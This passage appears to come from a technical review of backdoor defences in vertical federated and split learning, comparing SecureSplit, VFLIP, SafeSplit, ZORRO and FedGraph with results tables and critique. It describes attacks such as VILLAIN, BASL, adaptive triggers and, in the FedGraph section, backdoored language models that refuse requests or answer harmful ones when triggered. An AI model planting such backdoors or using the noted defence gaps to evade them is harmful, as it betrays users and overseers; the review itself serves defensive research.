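In Chen, Xiang and colleagues' tests, noise left VILLAIN's ASR above 99% on three of four datasets. On CINIC-10, it gave no protection and lowered main-task accuracy by 17 points. Noise worked better than UBD against label replacement on NUS-WIDE, but it lowered accuracy by 13 points. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of ASR was 25 points for label replacement and 39 for VILLAIN, so noise may have stopped the attacks in some runs and failed in others.

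Neither the UBD study nor the FILTER study tests sparsification, so the conflict between the earlier results remains unresolved.

Hu and colleagues tested a more drastic defence, in which the active party sends fake gradients to hide the labels. On CIFAR-10, this cut VILLAIN's attack success rate from 91.0% to 5.5%, but main-task accuracy fell from 72.3% to 31.7%. BASL's rose from 94.0% to 100.0%. Hiding the labels does little to stop BASL because its attacker starts with labelled samples.

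### SecureSplit: a majority of samples

Dou, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *SecureSplit*, filter embeddings throughout training in what they call split learning, although the set-up matches vertical learning here. In each round, the active party takes these steps:

1. It joins the parties' embeddings for each sample and compresses the result to two numbers with UMAP, a method that keeps neighbouring points close together.
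2. It expands these numbers back to the original number of dimensions with a polynomial transformation, which is meant to exaggerate the differences between clean and poisoned samples.
3. It takes the median of each element as the centre and finds the smallest radius $R$ that contains half of the samples.
4. It enlarges the radius to

$$R_{\text{adp}}=\Big(1+\frac{1}{\alpha+\sigma}\Big)R$$

and keeps only the samples inside it.

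Here $\sigma$ is the variance of the transformed embeddings, and $\alpha$ is 1.5 by default. The radius grows by half if $\sigma$ is 0.5, but only by a tenth if $\sigma$ is 8.5. Dou and colleagues expect poisoning to increase the variance, so the filter is stricter when an attack seems likely. Filtering the untransformed embeddings left VILLAIN's ASR on CIFAR-10 at 61% or more, so the first two steps are necessary.

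The main tests covered CIFAR-10, MNIST, CINIC-10 and ImageNette, with one malicious party among four and a poisoning rate of 1%. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results, including a comparison with *VFLIP*, which uses an autoencoder to find and repair abnormal embeddings. In the adaptive attack, the attacker has full knowledge of SecureSplit and adjusts the trigger accordingly.

| Attack | ASR: none / VFLIP / SecureSplit | Main-task accuracy: none / VFLIP / SecureSplit |
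|---|---|---|
| VILLAIN | 76% / 17% / 6% | 84% / 76% / 85% |
| Overwriting trigger | 72% / 9% / 5% | 82% / 74% / 85% |
| BadVFL (Naseri and colleagues) | 47% / 13% / 4% | 80% / 76% / 85% |
| BASL | 72% / 9% / 7% | 83% / 73% / 83% |
| Adaptive attack | 79% / 15% / 8% | 83% / 76% / 87% |

SecureSplit kept ASR below 10% on the other three datasets too. Noise was much less effective, leaving VILLAIN's ASR on CIFAR-10 at 57%.

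The accuracy figures raise some doubt about these results. Dou and colleagues describe the CIFAR-10 networks as fully connected, a design that usually does much worse on photographs than a convolutional one. Yet they report 80% to 84% accuracy without a defence, while Hu and colleagues' convolutional ResNet-18 reached only about 68% with four parties.

SecureSplit assumes that a majority of training samples are clean, but makes no direct assumption about how many parties are honest. This suits vertical learning, where a majority vote among parties would be impossible with one attacker and one honest party. With three malicious parties out of eight, the ASR on CIFAR-10 with SecureSplit was between 4% and 14%.

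However, clean samples are not always the majority. The universal adversarial backdoor puts its trigger on every sample during one pass, so triggered embeddings would then define what counts as normal. A clean sample can also be far from the centre because its class is rare. The four datasets all have ten classes of similar size, so it is unclear from the tests whether SecureSplit would discard samples from rare classes, such as borrowers who default. *ProtoGuard-SL* (2026) instead filters embeddings by how consistent they are with their own class, which should reduce this risk. It reports a large drop in attack success with little effect on main-task accuracy.

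### Checking embeddings at inference

A passive party may be able to steer the predictions of even a clean top model at inference, so the active party also needs to check the embeddings it receives for each query. Zhao and colleagues point out that the active party sees every party's embedding and can look for one that does not fit the others. But honest parties' features can also disagree, so a strict check would sometimes reject genuine data.

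Zhao and colleagues prefer mitigation to detection alone in vertical learning, which makes sense because the active party still needs a prediction after it rejects an embedding. VFLIP is meant to make that prediction possible by repairing the embedding, but it lowered accuracy by 4 to 10 points in Dou and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests.

*General test-time backdoor detection in split neural network-based vertical federated learning* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) scores each sample at inference on class activation probability and class activation contribution. These scores use the association between triggered samples and the target class, and differences in how the model responds to clean and triggered samples. Yuan and colleagues report high detection accuracy on tabular and image data.

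This approach could in principle catch an attack that doesn't poison training, since an amplified embedding may also produce an unusual response. But the method appeared before Liu and colleagues' triggerless attack, and a detector designed around learned triggers may miss an embedding that resembles the target class.

### SafeSplit: comparing successive clients

In three-part split learning, a poisoned update affects every client whose turn comes later. Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSplit*, have the server check its own layers after each client's turn and return to an earlier version if necessary. With $N$ clients, the procedure is:

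1. The server saves its layers $B_t$ after each turn and keeps the last $N$ versions.
2. It applies the discrete cosine transform to each client's change, which rewrites a grid of numbers as a mixture of slow and fast waves, and keeps the slow ones:

$$S_t=\text{DCT}_{\text{low}}(B_t-B_{t-1}).$$

3. It adds up the distances from each $S_t$ to its $N/2+1$ nearest neighbours. A large total means that the client's change was unlike most others.
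4. It makes a similar comparison using a "rotational" measure,

$$R_t=\frac{\arctan(B_t)-\arctan(B_{t-1})}{2\pi\,\Delta t}.$$

5. It accepts a version only if both of its scores are among the $N/2+1$ lowest. The next client starts from the most recent accepted version, together with the matching first and last layers.

The first measure is based on the idea that teaching a model new behaviour mainly changes the slow waves, and that a backdoor contradicts what honest clients have taught the model. The second is harder to justify. Rieger and colleagues say it captures direction and is robust to scaling, but for small weights $\arctan(w)$ is almost equal to $w$, so the formula gives little more than the ordinary change in each weight, and doubling that change roughly doubles the result.

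SafeSplit also requires more than half of the clients to be honest. If six of ten clients were malicious and made similar changes, the server would treat those changes as normal. Even with no attacker, at least four of the last ten versions fail each check, so the server can discard honest work. A client whose work is discarded still gets another turn in the next round.

Rieger and colleagues tested ten clients, two of them malicious.

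| Dataset | Trigger | ASR | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cars in front of stripes | 59.3% → 0.0% | 66.6% → 62.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Coloured rectangle | 100.0% → 0.3% | 66.6% → 66.4% |
| MNIST | White rectangle | 86.2% → 0.0% | 98.7% → 98.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | White rectangle | 79.8% → 3.4% | 83.0% → 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Coloured rectangle | 93.3% → 0.1% | 76.8% → 76.5% |
| GTSRB | Coloured rectangle | 30.0% → 0.6% | 58.0% → 63.7% |

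ASR also stayed at 0% when the attacker knew the server's layers and trained to lower its rotational score. Dou and colleagues got much worse results when they re-tested SafeSplit with the same numbers of clients and attackers. ASR fell only from 94% to 32% on CIFAR-10 and remained between 15% and 27% on three other datasets. SecureSplit, adapted to this kind of training, kept ASR between 4% and 8%. Dou and colleagues do not explain why their SafeSplit results differ so much from the original results.

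### ZORRO: checks by the clients

*ZORRO* (Sheybani, Rieger and colleagues, 2025) moves the check to the clients, which hold the first and last layers that the server cannot inspect. Each client receives several saved versions of these layers and continues training from the most trusted one. It then adds its own version to the set, scores all of them for signs of poisoning, removes the worst and passes the rest to the next client.

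A malicious client could lie about its scores, so ZORRO requires a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its private inputs. A client that skips the check cannot produce a valid proof, so the others can identify and exclude it. The proof does not guarantee that the check catches every backdoor.

Sheybani and colleagues report an ASR below 6% and less than 10 seconds of extra work for a client with a million parameters. Unlike SafeSplit, the method makes no assumption about the share of malicious clients, but it assumes that the server does not collude with them.

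### FedGraph: finding clients that agree too closely

A server that averages updates can filter them before they enter the shared model. Most filters look for outliers, but *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this works poorly when clients fine-tune a language model. Malicious clients share a goal, so their updates resemble each other more than those of honest clients, whose data varies.

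In each round, FedGraph links every pair of clients whose updates have a cosine similarity above 0.8. It then describes each client by three numbers: how many links it has, how often it lies on the shortest path between other clients, and how close it is to the rest of the network. A clustering algorithm searches for a group containing more than half of the clients, and the server ignores all clients outside it.

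FedGraph therefore assumes an honest majority, as SafeSplit does. It also needs at least two malicious clients for their similarity to stand out.

Chen, Xu and colleagues ran tests with ten clients, up to four of them malicious, using low-rank adapters on LLaMA2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The table gives the LLaMA2-7B results, averaged over five kinds of trigger. Each cell shows how often the model gave the attacker's intended output without the trigger and with it.

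| Attacker's aim | Plain averaging: without / with trigger | FedGraph: without / with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Negative sentiment | 1.0% / 68.1% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Refusing requests | 0.4% / 61.3% | 0.0% / 6.6% |
| Answering harmful requests | 44.0% / 47.2% | 0.4% / 7.2% |
| Misclassifying film reviews | 45.3% / 71.6% | 40.2% / 40.7% |

The abstract's claim that FedGraph consistently reduces ASR below 10% does not hold for film reviews, where ASR is still 40.7%. But the defence works better there than the ASR alone would suggest, because the trigger no longer makes much difference. The attack on harmful requests was hardly a backdoor even before the defence, since the model answered them almost as often without the trigger.

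For the negative-sentiment attacks, FedGraph excluded 95.5% of malicious clients and 2.3% of honest ones. FreqFed, an older filter, excluded 23.3% of malicious clients and 51.7% of honest ones. Zhao, Hu and Liu found FreqFed far more effective when honest clients held poisoned instruction data, so its performance seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

It is hard to judge how much FedGraph reduces accuracy. Chen, Xu and colleagues measured a perplexity of 353 with FedGraph and 255,749 with plain averaging, where lower perplexity means better text prediction. A model that gave equal probability to each of LLaMA's 32,000 tokens would score 32,000, so something was badly wrong with the undefended model or the measurement. Standard noise stopped every negative-sentiment attack but made the output nonsensical.

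### Attacks that these tests leave out

**Malicious servers in split learning.** None of the defences above was designed to stop SFI, IBAS or Dullahan, and none of their published tests covers these attacks. SafeSplit, SecureSplit and ZORRO depend on an honest server. Rieger and colleagues exclude malicious servers partly because a server is identifiable and has a reputation to protect. A client could examine the gradients it receives, but Pu and colleagues' Dullahan attack leaves these unaltered. If the client eventually receives the whole network, it could run Neural Cleanse on real inputs.

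**Other vertical attacks.** The published tests of UBD, FILTER and SecureSplit omit the universal adversarial backdoor, TECB, LFBA, LR-BA, Silent Poisoning, Xuan and colleagues' BadVFL and Lee and colleagues' cooperative attack. The cooperative attack would usefully test checks between parties, because half the parties in its main experiments were malicious and could support one another's false evidence.

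These three defences also have no published results against the triggerless attack, *VTarbel* or adversarial dominating inputs, all of which act only at inference. Liu and colleagues' limit on embedding length only partly addresses the triggerless attack.

**A malicious aggregator.** FedGraph cannot protect clients from a server that poisons the language model after averaging, because that same server runs the defence.
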